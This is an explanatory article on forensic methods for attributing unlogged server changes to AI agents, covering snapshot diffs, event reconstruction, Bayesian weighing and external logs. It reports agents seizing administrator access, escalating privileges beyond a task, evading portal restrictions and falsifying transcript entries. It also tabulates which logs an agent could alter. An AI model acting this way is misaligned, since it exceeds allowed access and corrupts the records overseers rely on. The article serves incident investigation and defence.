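# Attributing Unlogged System Changes to AI Agents in Incident Investigations

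## What an unlogged change is and what an investigator has to show

After an incident on a computer system, investigators often find unlogged changes, which are changes made by actions that no available record shows. If AI agents (AI models that run in a loop with tools that let them act on a computer) had access to the system, investigators have to work out whether one of them made the change, largely by comparing the system's state before and after it.

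On 5 July 2026, incident responders at OpenAI examined an internal package server, from which other programs download software, and found a user account, repositories and plugins that nobody had authorised. OpenAI's technical report treats these, together with related configuration changes, as signs of an administrator-level compromise. An investigator who finds an extra account on a server still needs other evidence to show who or what created it, and when.

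The state of a system is everything it holds at one moment, including files, database rows, accounts and settings. A snapshot is a saved copy of a state, such as a disk image or a nightly backup, and a diff is the list of differences between two snapshots. Suppose a firm's backup from 02:00 on Monday contains 4,000 customer rows and its backup from 02:00 on Tuesday contains only 3,900 of them. The diff is the 100 missing rows. Many databases also keep a log, a file in which the software records certain kinds of events. If the log shows a delete command at 14:10 with an account name beside it, the change is logged and the investigation may be short. If investigators find no such entry anywhere they can look, the loss of the 100 rows is an unlogged change. Whether a change counts as unlogged therefore depends on the investigator, since a record may be on a server that only some investigators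 can access.

Agents act through tool calls, which are single actions that the model requests, such as a shell command or a database write. Software around the model carries out each call and returns the result. An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, and a transcript is the stored record of that run, with its messages, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew on about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI incident, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. The software that runs the agent writes the transcript, while the database or server writes its own log, so an investigator may have one without the other. Actions also leave traces, which are lasting marks of any kind, whether or not anyone intended them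 as a record.

### Five claims inside "the agent did it"

Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, ask whether an AI system caused a specific event and, if so, what triggered its action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call this the foundational attribution question.

In one of Schneider and Breitinger's scenarios, an autonomous drone films a football match. An attacker has altered its vision system so that the drone recognises one player by her shirt number and drops on her when she comes near the sideline. The investigator has the drone and can read values from its memory while it runs, but has no source code. The investigator asks how likely this system was to make the observed decisions, compared with other models. Schneider and Breitinger expect that the answer will often be circumstantial, for instance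 that the suspect system reacts more strongly than other models do to objects connected with the incident. They exclude direct identifiers such as network addresses.

That scenario takes a good deal for granted. There is one drone, and there are witnesses who know when and where it fell. An investigator with a diff and no log starts without any of this, and "the agent did it" then turns out to contain five separate claims:

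1. The change happened within a certain window of time.
2. A certain account or process made it.
3. An agent was driving that account or process.
4. It was this run, of this model.
5. The agent acted without instruction.

An investigator can establish any of these without establishing the next. The two backups show that the customer rows disappeared within a 24-hour window, but not which account removed them. Anyone with delete rights could have done it in that time, and so could a scheduled clean-up job that nobody remembered.

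Suppose next that part of a log survives and ties the deletion to one developer's account. She had given a coding agent her access token that week, but she also typed commands herself. If she typed the deletion command, the account correctly identifies her and the agent was not responsible. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine says that borrowed user tokens and shared service accounts make attribution difficult, and recommends giving each agent its own identity.

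An investigator can also be right that an agent was involved without knowing which one. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the model-hosting company published on 16 July, attributed an intrusion into its production systems to an autonomous agent framework. The company had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI linked its own agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Material left behind by one agent can also mislead investigators about which model was involved. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model used keys and code that earlier agents had left in a cache to regain administrator access, so matching the keys to their first users would have identified the wrong model.

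The claim that an agent acted without instruction is the hardest to pin down, because an instruction can specify a goal without specifying the means. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a test social-media site so that the post's update time showed a particular value. The interface had no control for setting the time. The agent discovered that its browser ran with root privileges (full control of the machine), overwrote the configuration that governs who may use such privileges, and then changed the time. The run and the model responsible are known, but only the configuration change was made without instruction, since the task called for the timestamp.

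Instructions can also reach an agent from sources other than its user. In the July incident, the original prompts limited each agent to one permitted method, but the agents later read requests from other agents, which METR thinks they may have taken for instructions. Outsiders can also plant instructions in a document the agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection. To show that an agent acted on its own, an investigator therefore needs to know both what its user typed and what else the agent read before it acted.

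Investigators can work through the list in any order. Someone who has a transcript can start with a delete command in a known run and then check whether the database changed at that time. Not every investigation needs the whole list. Responders who want to shut off access can stop once they have identified the account, while a finding about how a model behaves requires establishing the run, the model and the instructions.

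### How a record goes missing

Records go missing in five ways, and knowing which one applies can help identify who made the change. If a log disappeared an hour after the change, from a server where only two accounts could delete it, the investigator has good reason to examine those accounts. There is no such lead if the log never existed.

The record of a change may never have been written. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, an interview about incidents in which employees use AI tools without approval, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes asking clients for logs and hearing three days later that they cannot find them or do not store them. Some had wrongly believed they were logging certain events. With AI systems, much of the most useful evidence is also short-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine layers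 of AI evidence by how fast they vanish. The first to go is the memory of the processors that run the model, which an investigator can usually recover only if someone installed the means to capture it before the incident. The second is the full text that the model received, including its instructions and retrieved documents, which is usually lost once the request ends unless somebody saved it. Ordinary request logs are easy to copy when they exist, but the main obstacle is often that they do not. The EU AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk systems by requiring automatic event recording.

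Other records expire because most organisations keep logs for a limited period and then overwrite them. Wityak says the time available to collect them starts running out as soon as the incident occurs. Firewall records of outbound connections to AI platforms, such as OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's, are the most likely to be gone already, and are often unavailable by the time her team arrives. This is one practitioner's description of her own cases, and she doesn't specify a number of days. The loss matters for attribution because an agent that uses a hosted model has to contact the provider repeatedly as it works, so the firewall entries would have shown that something on that machine was communicating with a model at the time of the change. Without them, it is much harder to link the account that made the change to an agent.

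A reset can also destroy a record. Agents commonly work inside containers, disposable computing environments that an operator can restart from a clean copy. METR found that most of the transcripts it examined lacked a small part of the run, apparently in part because of container resets. A reset wiped recent activity from the transcript and set the agent's memory back to an earlier point, but messages the agent had already written to the shared server remained. A reset can therefore produce an unlogged change by erasing the record of an action whose effect persists outside the container.

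An altered record is in some ways worse than a missing one, because an investigator may rely on it. METR estimates that agents falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, though it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

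Finally, the record may be intact but held by another organisation, so the party that first suffers the harm is often the least able to get the evidence that would explain it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case in which a financial advice firm deploys another company's agent, and the agent makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm has the prompts, tool-call records and policy-check logs. The company that supplies the model has its weights (the numbers that training produced) and its training data. A regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the other two hand over, and there is no standard procedure for making a provider disclose the rest.

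Delay makes this worse. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. The agency concerned, Services Australia, received notice on 10 September, twelve weeks later. Any logs of the incident that the agency kept for less than twelve weeks would have expired by then, and the agent's transcript, if anyone kept it, was held by someone else.

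### Why agents are harder to place than ordinary programs

In one respect, an agent's changes should be easier to investigate than a shell script's, because the transcript may contain the model's written reason for an action. Without the transcript, investigators lose that advantage, and an agent's behaviour is harder to reconstruct than that of most software.

Shared credentials are one reason attribution is difficult. Ordinary programs share them too, but if three scripts use one service account, an investigator can check all three. OpenAI deliberately gave many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server, so an access-log entry with that credential could have come from any of them. To identify the run, an investigator would also need evidence such as a machine address or a task-specific file name.

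The runs may also be nearly indistinguishable. The cybersecurity tests behind the July incident launched tens of thousands of agents, some of them exact duplicates working on the same task. Schneider and Breitinger's comparison of the suspect system with other models can help show that one model was a more likely source of an action than another. It can't distinguish between two runs of the same model with the same prompt, because the action is equally likely from either. Investigators can separate those runs only by what differed between them, such as when each was active, which machine it used, and what it read.

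An agent's actions are also not fixed in advance. A clean-up script that deletes files older than 30 days will do so every time, and an investigator can read the script and predict which files should be missing. Schneider and Breitinger consider the inside of a neural network more tractable than ordinary software in this respect, because its computations run in a fixed order. But an agent's branching happens outside the network, in the sequence of tool calls, where each call depends on the result of the last. In May 2026 an OpenAI agent whose task needed an inaccessible protein database file left a note on a package server asking other agents to upload it. The task description would have given an investigator no reason to look for the agent's effects there.

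Running the agent again is an obvious but weak test of whether it made the change. According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a faithful replay may depend on the model version, the random seed, the inference settings, the documents retrieved, the condition of the tools, and any update the provider has made since. *AI Forensics* (2020), an earlier version of *Towards AI forensics*, warned that owners may alter an AI system and that the system may change through its own learning. So if the agent deletes the 100 customer rows again on replay, the investigator learns only that it can do this, and perhaps that it tends to. If it doesn't delete them, it may still have done so the first time.

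## What two snapshots can prove, and how rival causes are weighed

Rerunning an agent shows little more than what it can do, so an investigator who has no record of a change has to reason from the system's saved states. In an invented example, an administrator account called svc-build7 appears in a server's 06:00 snapshot but not in its 02:00 snapshot, and no available log shows who created it. Three candidate causes were active that night: an agent run, a nightly maintenance job and an on-call engineer. The investigator first works out which sequences of events could lead from the 02:00 state to the 06:00 state, then estimates how probable each cause is.

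### Every history that fits both snapshots

*Defining Event Reconstruction of Digital Crime Scenes* (Carrier and Spafford, 2004) borrows event reconstruction from physical crime scenes, where it means explaining why a piece of evidence has the characteristics it has. On a computer, that explanation is a history, which Carrier's *A hypothesis-based approach to digital forensic investigations* defines as the states that existed and the events that occurred on the computer. In Carrier's account, an investigation's goal is to make valid inferences about that history. Most of the investigator's observations are indirect, so she has to propose hypotheses about the missing parts and test them against what she can see.

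Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel gave this task a mathematical form in 2004. *Evidential Relevance and Expressiveness of Digital Traces* (Gruber, 2024) summarises the task as finding all the sequences of events that could have ended in the observed final state and that agree with every clue about the past. The system is modelled as a finite state machine, which consists of a set of possible states Q, a set of possible events Σ, and a rule that gives the next state for each pair of state and event. *Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction* (James, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2013) writes the rule as δ: Q × Σ → Q. Each pair leads to exactly one next state, but a state can have many predecessors. Gladyshev and Patel's method starts at the final state, lists every pair of state and event that could have come just before it, and repeats the step for each state found. The investigator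 keeps only the histories that agree with her observations.

Two states are enough for the account: absent and present. A create event turns absent into present, and a delete event does the reverse. "Create" here covers anything that makes the account appear, including an engineer who restores an old copy of the user list. Working back from 06:00, the last event that changed anything must have been a creation. Before it the account was absent, either because it had never existed or because something had deleted it. These histories all fit:

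- The agent run creates the account, and nobody touches it again.
- The nightly job creates it, or the engineer does, and nobody touches it again.
- The agent run creates it at 02:30, the nightly job deletes it at 03:00, and the engineer creates an account with the same name at 05:00.
- The engineer creates it, deletes it as a mistake, and the agent run creates it again.

The list of possible histories is endless, because another deletion and creation can always be added. If any of the three causes could take any step, there are 3 histories with one event, 27 with three and 243 with five. Every history includes at least one creation between 02:00 and 06:00, with no deletion after the last creation. The two snapshots prove only this, so they can't show which cause was responsible.

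Suppose the investigator finds proof that the agent run created svc-build7 at 02:30. This doesn't show that the agent created the account that exists at 06:00. In the history where the engineer recreates the account at 05:00, the agent's account is gone and a new one has the same name. To connect the two, she has to show that nobody deleted the account in between, or find something that distinguishes one svc-build7 from another. If the server gives every new account an internal number and never reuses one, comparing the numbers at 02:30 and 06:00 would settle the question.

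If a 04:00 snapshot didn't contain the account, the investigator could rule out every history in which an account created before 04:00 lasted until 06:00. The account on the server now therefore couldn't be the one the agent created at 02:30. The agent run would remain a candidate, because it could have created the account again after 04:00. Even a run that ended at 03:30 would remain a candidate if it could have scheduled a command that created the account at 05:00. The two-state model doesn't include scheduled commands, so an investigator who relied on it would rule out that run too early. She would have to add pending commands to the state and work backwards again.

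When a system has tighter rules, the same method can identify who acted. James and colleagues work through a dispute invented by Gladyshev and Patel. Alice and Bob share the cost of a network printer, and Alice says she has never used it. The printer puts each new job in the first free slot of a directory and accepts only one waiting job per user. After printing a job, it marks the slot as deleted, but the owner's name stays until another job overwrites it. All the slots were empty at the start, and now the first two each hold a deleted job of Bob's. Bob alone could not have reached the second slot, because he can't have two jobs waiting at once. Alice's job must have occupied the first slot when Bob's went into the second, and a later job of Bob's then overwrote hers.

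James and colleagues reach the same answer mechanically. They model the printer as a state machine with three events (Alice prints, Bob prints, the printer finishes a job). They then build a second machine for Alice's statement that allows every event except her printing. No sequence of events that both machines allow ends in the observed state, so her statement can't be true if the model is right.

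Most of the exclusions here come from the printer's rules. Knowing how a server works excludes far less, because anyone with the right to create accounts on it can do so at any time, in any order. James and colleagues make the general point that if every state can be reached from every other, a first and a last observation with nothing known in between may exclude no event at all.

Scale is the other difficulty. Gruber notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the number of loop-free histories grows exponentially with the number of states. Even with a model checker, a program that can test a statement about all histories without listing each one, he could handle only about 1,024 yes-or-no variables, or 128 bytes of storage. Investigators therefore have to model a small part of a system, as with the account, and how reliable their conclusion is depends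 on what they choose to include.

### Traces that only one action leaves

An investigator often needs to know only whether one particular action must have happened, not every possible history. The answer can be yes, no or undetermined. *Characteristic evidence, counter evidence and reconstruction problems in forensic computing* (Dewald, 2015) introduced two kinds of evidence for such questions. Characteristic evidence of an action consists of marks that the action leaves but no action in a stated comparison set does. Characteristic counter-evidence consists of marks that rule out the action.

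Suppose the agent's software writes a task number into the description of every account it creates, and neither the nightly job nor the engineer's usual command writes anything there. A task number in svc-build7's description is then characteristic evidence of the agent run, relative to the job and the engineer. If instead the agent's software puts every new account in a group called "automation" and svc-build7 belongs to no group, that is counter-evidence, provided nobody changed the account's groups afterwards.

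Gruber writes Dewald's definition as a subtraction. An action's characteristic evidence is every combination of values it sets, minus those that the other actions and the starting state could have supplied between them. The result depends on which other actions the investigator includes, and it can only shrink as she adds more. Once she adds another run working on the same task, the task number is characteristic of neither run. Finding characteristic evidence proves that the action happened, but its absence doesn't rule the action out, since somebody may have blanked the description field.

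Dewald's calculation also misses evidence, because it covers only what an action changes directly. In one of Gruber's example programs, one action raises a flag and another can run only while the flag is up. Finding the effect of the second action proves that something raised the flag earlier, even if the flag is now down. To include such cases, Gruber, Humml and colleagues (2023) defined two wider classes. Sufficient evidence of an action is any condition that the system can't reach unless the action has already happened. Necessary evidence is any condition that holds in every state after the action, so if it is absent, the action never took place.

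In the printer case, a deleted job of Bob's in the second slot is sufficient evidence that Alice printed, although her name appears nowhere. There is no necessary evidence of her printing, because later jobs can overwrite any slot, so a directory without her name doesn't prove that she didn't print. On most servers, an administrator can likewise edit or delete almost anything, so the absence of an agent's usual marks seldom shows that the agent did nothing.

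In *From Clues to Causal Chains*, Hornung and Gruber (2026) propose using software to search for possible histories with methods from automated planning. In their example, which resembles an unlogged change, an illegal file on a disk may have arrived as an email attachment, from a USB stick or as a download through the Tor browser. The investigator describes each event by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. A solver then searches for combinations of events that explain all the traces and the final state. Hornung and Gruber have modelled only simple examples, and leave open whether the approach yields more than existing techniques.

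### Weighing the causes that remain

Usually several causes will still be possible after all this, and the investigator has to estimate how probable each one is. Suppose that before she considers the account's name, she assigns a probability of 0.2 to the agent run, 0.7 to the nightly job and 0.1 to the engineer. These are called prior weights because she assigns them before considering that piece of evidence. The name, svc-build7, fits a pattern that this model often uses for the accounts it creates. The probability of a name that fits the pattern is 0.3 if the agent run created the account, 0.001 if the nightly job did and 0.01 if the engineer did.

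Suppose such an account appears on 10,000 nights. The agent run created it on 2,000 of them, the job on 7,000 and the engineer on 1,000. The name fits the pattern on 600 of the agent's nights, 7 of the job's and 10 of the engineer's. Of the 617 nights with a fitting name, the agent run created the account on 600, or about 97%.

This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is

P(cause | evidence) = P(cause) × P(evidence | cause) ÷ P(evidence).

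The bar means "given". The last term, P(evidence), is the total probability of a fitting name from any cause, here 0.06 + 0.0007 + 0.001 = 0.0617. Gladyshev, in *Probabilistic reasoning for digital forensics*, teaches the rule as a procedure for editing a table. The investigator sets the probability of every outcome that contradicts the evidence to zero, then scales up the others until they add to one. The scaling factor here is 1 ÷ 0.0617, or about 16.

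The likelihood ratio measures the name's contribution as evidence, separately from the prior weights. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Comparing the agent run with the nightly job gives a ratio of 0.3 ÷ 0.001, or 300, and comparing it with the engineer gives 30. The investigator multiplies the prior odds by the ratio, so odds of 2 to 7 for the agent over the job become 600 to 7, or about 86 to 1. *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) explains that ISO 21043-4, an international standard on forensic interpretation, requires examiners to assess this ratio for each pair of explanations. Examiners may report it as a number or on a verbal scale.

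A ratio of 300 doesn't make the agent 300 times more likely than the job to have created the account, because that also depends on their prior weights. If the agent run had a prior weight of 0.0001 and the job 0.9, the job would still be 30 times more probable than the agent after the name was taken into account. The ratio for the agent run against "anything else" is about 141, and this ratio itself depends on prior weights, because it uses them to average the job's 0.001 and the engineer's 0.01. Two investigators who agree about the name can therefore get different ratios if they give the job different prior weights.

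The investigator then learns that a second run of the same model was active on the server that night, with the same access. She gives it the same prior weight, 0.2, and the same 0.3 probability of choosing a fitting name. The weights now add to 1.2, which is fine because the rule rescales them.

| Candidate cause | Prior weight | Probability of a fitting name | Result with three causes | Result with the second run added |
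|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 97.2% | 49.3% |
| Nightly job | 0.7 | 0.001 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Engineer | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Second agent run | 0.2 | 0.3 | not considered | 49.3% |

The probability that this run created the account has fallen from 97% to 49%, although nobody found evidence clearing it. The probability that some run of this model created the account has risen to about 99%. These probabilities are enough to decide whether to cut off the model's access, but not to identify the right transcript.

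The likelihood ratio between the two runs is 1 for the account's name and for every other habit they share. If ten duplicate runs were equally placed to create the account, this evidence could not make any one of them more than 10% likely to have done so. Now suppose, in the two-run case, that a file in the new account's folder quotes a document only the first run had read. If the probability of finding that file is 0.2 when the first run created the account and 0.002 when any other candidate did, the probability that the first run created it returns to about 99%.

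### Where the numbers come from

Investigators have to estimate a weight such as 0.2 themselves. Gladyshev writes that probabilities can come from counting how often something has happened in comparable trials, or from personal belief, which can be measured by the odds at which a person would bet.

Where past records exist, the investigator can use them to estimate the weights. Suppose they show that the nightly job creates an administrator account on 7 nights in 1,000, agent runs on 2 and engineers on 1. Given that one account has appeared, those rates produce weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The investigator can often improve these estimates by examining each cause more closely. If she reads the job's script and finds no command that could create an account, the job's weight drops to nearly zero, whatever its past rate. For the agent, she can count account creations in saved transcripts of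 similar runs, but a new model version or a different task may make that count unreliable. The 0.3 has to be estimated from a separate count, since agents vary in the traces they leave.

Base rates matter even when a trace strongly suggests one cause. One of Gladyshev's exercises concerns a pub where 4% of customers get into fights, 65% of fights break a glass, and staff accidentally break one when serving 15% of customers. If a glass is broken, the probability that a fight broke it is only about 15%, because accidents break glasses much more often. Likewise, an agent that often leaves a certain kind of file behind may be an unlikely source of one if ordinary software produces such files every day.

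The investigator should also take the naming pattern from other runs and test the job and the engineer against it in the same way. If she looks at svc-build7 first and then decides that agents name things with "svc", a hyphen, a word and a digit, she has fitted the pattern to the evidence, and the comparison of 0.3 with 0.001 means very little.

A real case has many traces, and investigators can safely multiply their ratios only if the traces are independent once the cause is known. Suppose the account's description also fits a style typical of the model, with probabilities of 0.3 for the agent and 0.01 for the engineer, the same as for the name. Multiplying gives a ratio of 30 × 30, or 900. But anyone who copies the name from a template may copy the description too. If a fitting name is followed by a fitting description 90% of the time for the agent and 80% of the time for the engineer,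 the description raises the ratio only from 30 to about 34.

Investigators can track such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each hypothesis to the traces it makes more or less probable, and each arrow has a table of probabilities. Kwan and colleagues proposed using these networks for digital investigations in 2008, and Gruber counts them among the first to quantify digital evidence in this way. Overill and Silomon later estimated the odds of the "Trojan horse defence" in five common types of computer crime. In this defence, the accused claims that malicious software, not the user, put the incriminating material on the computer. A dispute over whether an engineer or an agent changed a server is much the same, since a person and a program sharing one machine are both possible causes.

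Gruber objects that the probabilities in these networks are subjective. The researchers got them by interviewing experts, and digital forensics has no reliable statistical model like those used in DNA comparison. He thinks none of the approaches is ready for immediate, universal use. Tse and colleagues responded to part of the problem by proposing two ways to check whether Kwan's networks are valid. Gruber develops an alternative that needs no invented numbers, in which a trace supports a hypothesis, refutes it or does neither. But he concedes that it cannot express uncertainty, which almost every investigation involves.

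A better reply to the objection is to vary the guesses and see how much the result changes. Cutting the agent run's prior weight from 0.2 to 0.02 and giving the difference to the nightly job lowers the original three-cause result from 97% to 76%. Keeping the original weights but raising the job's probability of producing a fitting name from 0.001 to 0.05 lowers it to 62.5%. So the investigator should find out how the job chooses names before arguing about how often agents create accounts. Overill and Chow used Bayesian networks similarly, to find which items of evidence most influence the main hypothesis and should be collected first. Because the inputs are expert guesses, the investigator can defend the claim that the agent run is much more probable than the job, but not a figure as precise as 97%.

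### Actions that leave no difference

A diff can only show changes that are still there. An agent that reads all 4,000 rows of a customer table and sends a copy elsewhere leaves the table unchanged. In a state machine, reading is an event that leads from a state back to the same state. James and colleagues' simplest example has two states, A and B, and one event, which leads from A to B and from B back to B. Someone who knows the machine started in A and finds it in B can tell that the event happened at least once, but not how many times. Some systems record when a file was last opened. On those systems a read does change the state, but a diff shows it only if the snapshots include those times.

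Two snapshots also miss any change that was reversed between them. Suppose the agent gives itself administrator rights at 02:30, uses them, and gives them up at 03:10. Snapshots from 02:00 and 06:00 would show the same rights. Hourly snapshots would catch this change, because one falls at 03:00, but could miss a change that lasted from 03:05 to 03:55. An empty diff is therefore compatible with an agent that did nothing, one that copied everything, and one that reversed its changes.

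### When two causes were each enough

The calculation with prior weights also assumes that exactly one candidate created the account. Sometimes two are involved, and the investigator then has to define "caused" before she can say which of them did it.

The ordinary test is whether the account would exist without the agent's action. Suppose the agent run creates svc-build7 at 02:30, and the nightly job is set to create that account at 03:00 if it is missing. The job does nothing because the account already exists, but it would have created the account if the agent had not. The agent's action therefore fails the test, even though it created the account.

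Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causation handles such cases by holding some facts fixed. In the summary in *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026), an event is a cause if changing it changes the outcome while a chosen set of other facts is held fixed. The later version of the definition allows the investigator to hold those facts only at their actual values. The job did not create the account, so she holds that fact fixed and removes the agent's action. No account then appears, so the agent's action is a cause. The job's check at 03:00 is not a cause, because removing it makes no difference to the outcome, whichever actual facts she holds fixed.

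Suppose the agent and the engineer each switch on a setting in a different file, and the server creates the account if either setting is on. The server would still create the account without one of them, because the other is enough. Under Halpern and Pearl's original definition, the investigator may imagine the engineer's setting off, and the agent's setting then makes the difference, so each setting is a cause. Under the later definition, she must leave the engineer's setting on, as it actually was, so the agent's setting is not a cause by itself. The two settings together are the cause, and each is part of it. The investigator can therefore report the agent's action as a cause in its own right only under the original definition.

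Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act across interchangeable agents so that no single agent makes a difference. They also point to two limits of the theory. The investigator must already have a causal model, and a study with human subjects found that no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements. Künnemann (2017), in *Sufficient and necessary causation are dual*, adds that Halpern and Pearl's framework formalises necessary causes, while related work in computer security has formalised sufficient ones. Reporting that the agent's setting "was enough" to create the account is therefore a different claim from reporting that the setting "was needed".

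The snapshots can't show whether the agent created the account before the job's check or the job created it by itself, because the account looks the same at 06:00 either way. To apply the theory, the investigator needs the order of events and the contents of both settings files, which she has to get from sources other than the account.

### Causes missing from the list

The fall from 97% to 49% came from a cause that nobody had listed. Every result so far rests on the closed-world assumption, that the list of candidate causes is complete. In the printer case, for example, the argument against Alice works because she and Bob are the only users. If a third person could print, that person's job could have been in the first slot, and Alice might be telling the truth.

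An investigator can reserve some weight for causes she hasn't thought of, but she then has to guess how they would behave. Suppose she adds an unknown cause with a weight of 0.05 to the original three. If that cause had a 0.001 probability of producing a fitting name, the probability that the agent run made the change stays at about 97%. If it had a 0.3 probability of doing so, the probability for the agent run drops to 78%. An overlooked cause weakens the attribution most when it behaves like the suspect. When the suspect is an agent, the most likely such cause is another run of the same model.

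Kotsoglou and Biedermann describe the same problem in older forensic work. A firearms examiner compares the marks on a bullet with those from a suspect's gun and concludes that this gun fired it and no other gun in the world did. They distinguish the alternatives the examiner considered and ruled out from those she "silently obviated", or dismissed without examining. ISO 21043-4 permits such a categorical opinion when the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative, which sets the denominator of the likelihood ratio to zero. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that examining one gun can never justify that zero, and that the examiner is making a decision that belongs to the court. In the standard's defence, it treats these conclusions as opinions rather than facts, and its example is of excluding a source, not identifying one.

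Excluding an agent run is also much easier than attributing a change to it. To exclude a run, an investigator may need only facts about that run, such as that it started after 06:00, but to attribute the account to it she needs facts about everything else that could have created an account that night. She can make her list of possible causes more complete by starting with permissions rather than suspects, and finding out which credentials could create an administrator account and which people, programs and runs held each of them between 02:00 and 06:00. The list could still miss someone who stole a credential or got in through a flaw that didn't require one. And if many agent runs share a credential, as they did on OpenAI's package server, permissions can only narrow the cause to that group of runs.

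## Evidence that survives outside the agent's own log

When an agent's transcript is missing, an investigator can often date a change and connect it to an account or a machine because other programs and computers keep their own records. To investigate svc-build7, the account that appeared between the 02:00 and 06:00 snapshots, the investigator first preserves the system, then narrows the time window, lists everything that had the access to make the change, looks for traces that the agent did not write, and finally tests each candidate cause against those traces.

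The investigator preserves evidence first because ordinary use of the server destroys it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise collecting whatever will disappear soonest, even if longer-lasting evidence would prove more. Here that means copying the server's memory, then its disk, and leaving the old backups for later. Pausing the agent's container and copying it keeps the files inside, whereas restarting it may wipe them. The investigator disables the agent's credentials but doesn't delete any accounts, since deleting them would change the state she is studying. The agent's saved memory, its settings and the documents it searches can all change, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend keeping a dated copy of each with a hash (a short code computed from a file, which will be different if the file is later altered).

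She needs timestamped traces to narrow the window. Her list of candidates should include anything that held the necessary rights, such as remote-management tools and software that restores old files. Suppose the remaining candidates are the agent run (active from 02:10 to 02:50), the nightly job (03:00 to 03:20) and the engineer (04:40 to 05:30). A trace that dated the account's creation to within a few minutes would leave only one of them.

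### What other records can date or identify

File timestamps are the quickest evidence to check. Linux systems typically keep four for each file: its creation, last content change, last metadata change (such as to its permissions) and last read. If svc-build7's home folder has a creation time of 02:31:07, it was created when only the agent run was active, but the timestamp doesn't record which process or user created it. Each timestamp also holds only the latest event of its kind, so a file that changed at 02:31 and again at 05:00 shows only 05:00. Last-read times are even less reliable, because many systems skip most updates to them to save work.

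File-system journals can recover some of what the timestamps have lost. The Windows change journal lists file creations, deletions and renamings in order, with times, so it can reveal a file that existed for only ten minutes between two snapshots. The journal of ext4, a common Linux file system, is designed for repairing the disk after a crash and holds recent copies of file records, including old timestamps. Both journals have limited space and overwrite their oldest entries, and neither normally identifies who made a change.

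Databases keep a similar record for the same reason. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, writes each change to a write-ahead log before it updates the table, so that it can redo the work after a crash. This log can help explain how the 100 customer rows disappeared between two nightly backups. When PostgreSQL deletes a row, it leaves the old data in place, marked with the number of the transaction that deleted it, until a clean-up process reclaims the space. If all 100 rows carry the same number, one transaction removed them together, and the log records when it finished. A hundred different numbers, from transactions spread over an hour, would mean that a person or program deleted the rows one at a time. The log doesn't contain an account name, so the investigator has to compare its times with records of who was connected.

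More frequent backups narrow down when a change was made, and a backup of a log may contain entries that someone later removed from the original. Version histories, such as Git's for source code, store a name and a time with each change. In Git, both come from the machine that made the change, so an agent can enter any name. If the server that received the change logs uploads, that log is better evidence because it shows which account signed in.

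Cloud audit records are often the best substitute for a transcript. Cloud providers record commands that customers send them, usually with the time, credential and network address, so a single entry can connect a change to a credential and a machine. By default, providers commonly record administrative commands, such as creating an account, but customers often have to turn on logging for reads and writes to individual files.

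Network records show the addresses at each end of a connection, its start time and the amount of data transferred, but usually not the contents. An outgoing transfer at 02:35 of about the size of the customer table, for example, could reveal copying that left no diff. A model provider's billing records show how much text passed through the model under each customer's key in a given period. Heavy use at 02:31 would suggest that an agent was working then, but wouldn't show what it was doing. Websites, mail services and software registries that the agent contacted may also have logs, but the investigator has to persuade or compel their owners to share them.

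How much the investigator can rely on a trace depends partly on whether the suspected agent could have changed it. The table compares an agent that can write ordinary files and database rows with one that has administrator rights over the affected machine or cloud account.

| Source | What erases it | Agent with ordinary write access | Agent with administrator rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| File timestamps | The next change to the file | Can set some times on its own files | Can falsify all of them, with more effort |
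| File-system journal | New entries | Cannot edit it, but can flood it with new entries | Can delete it |
| Database write-ahead log | Routine recycling, unless someone archives it | Cannot edit it through ordinary database commands | Can delete its files |
| Backups | Scheduled deletion of old copies | Cannot alter them unless it can write to the backup store | Can alter copies that the machine can write to |
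| Version history | Rewriting of the history, followed by clean-up | Can invent names and times | Can also rewrite the server's copy, if it controls that server |
| Cloud audit records | Time limits on storage | Cannot alter them | Can often stop the recording, which usually leaves an entry |
| Network and billing records | Time limits on storage | Cannot alter them | Cannot alter them if another machine holds them |
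| Other organisations' logs | Time limits on storage | Cannot alter them | Cannot alter them without breaking in there too |

Sardianos and colleagues point out that tamper-evident logging proves that the entries in a log are genuine, but not that the log is complete. They propose numbering the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap.

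The investigator then tests every candidate against every trace, including traces the candidate should have left but didn't. If the nightly job writes a report whenever it creates an account, a missing report counts against the job. If the agent's machine made no connection to the server before 02:40, the agent run can hardly explain a folder created at 02:31.

### When clocks disagree

The folder's creation time comes from the server's clock, while the times of the agent run, the nightly job and the engineer's session come from other machines. If the server's clock was 35 minutes slow, the folder really appeared at 03:06, when only the nightly job was active.

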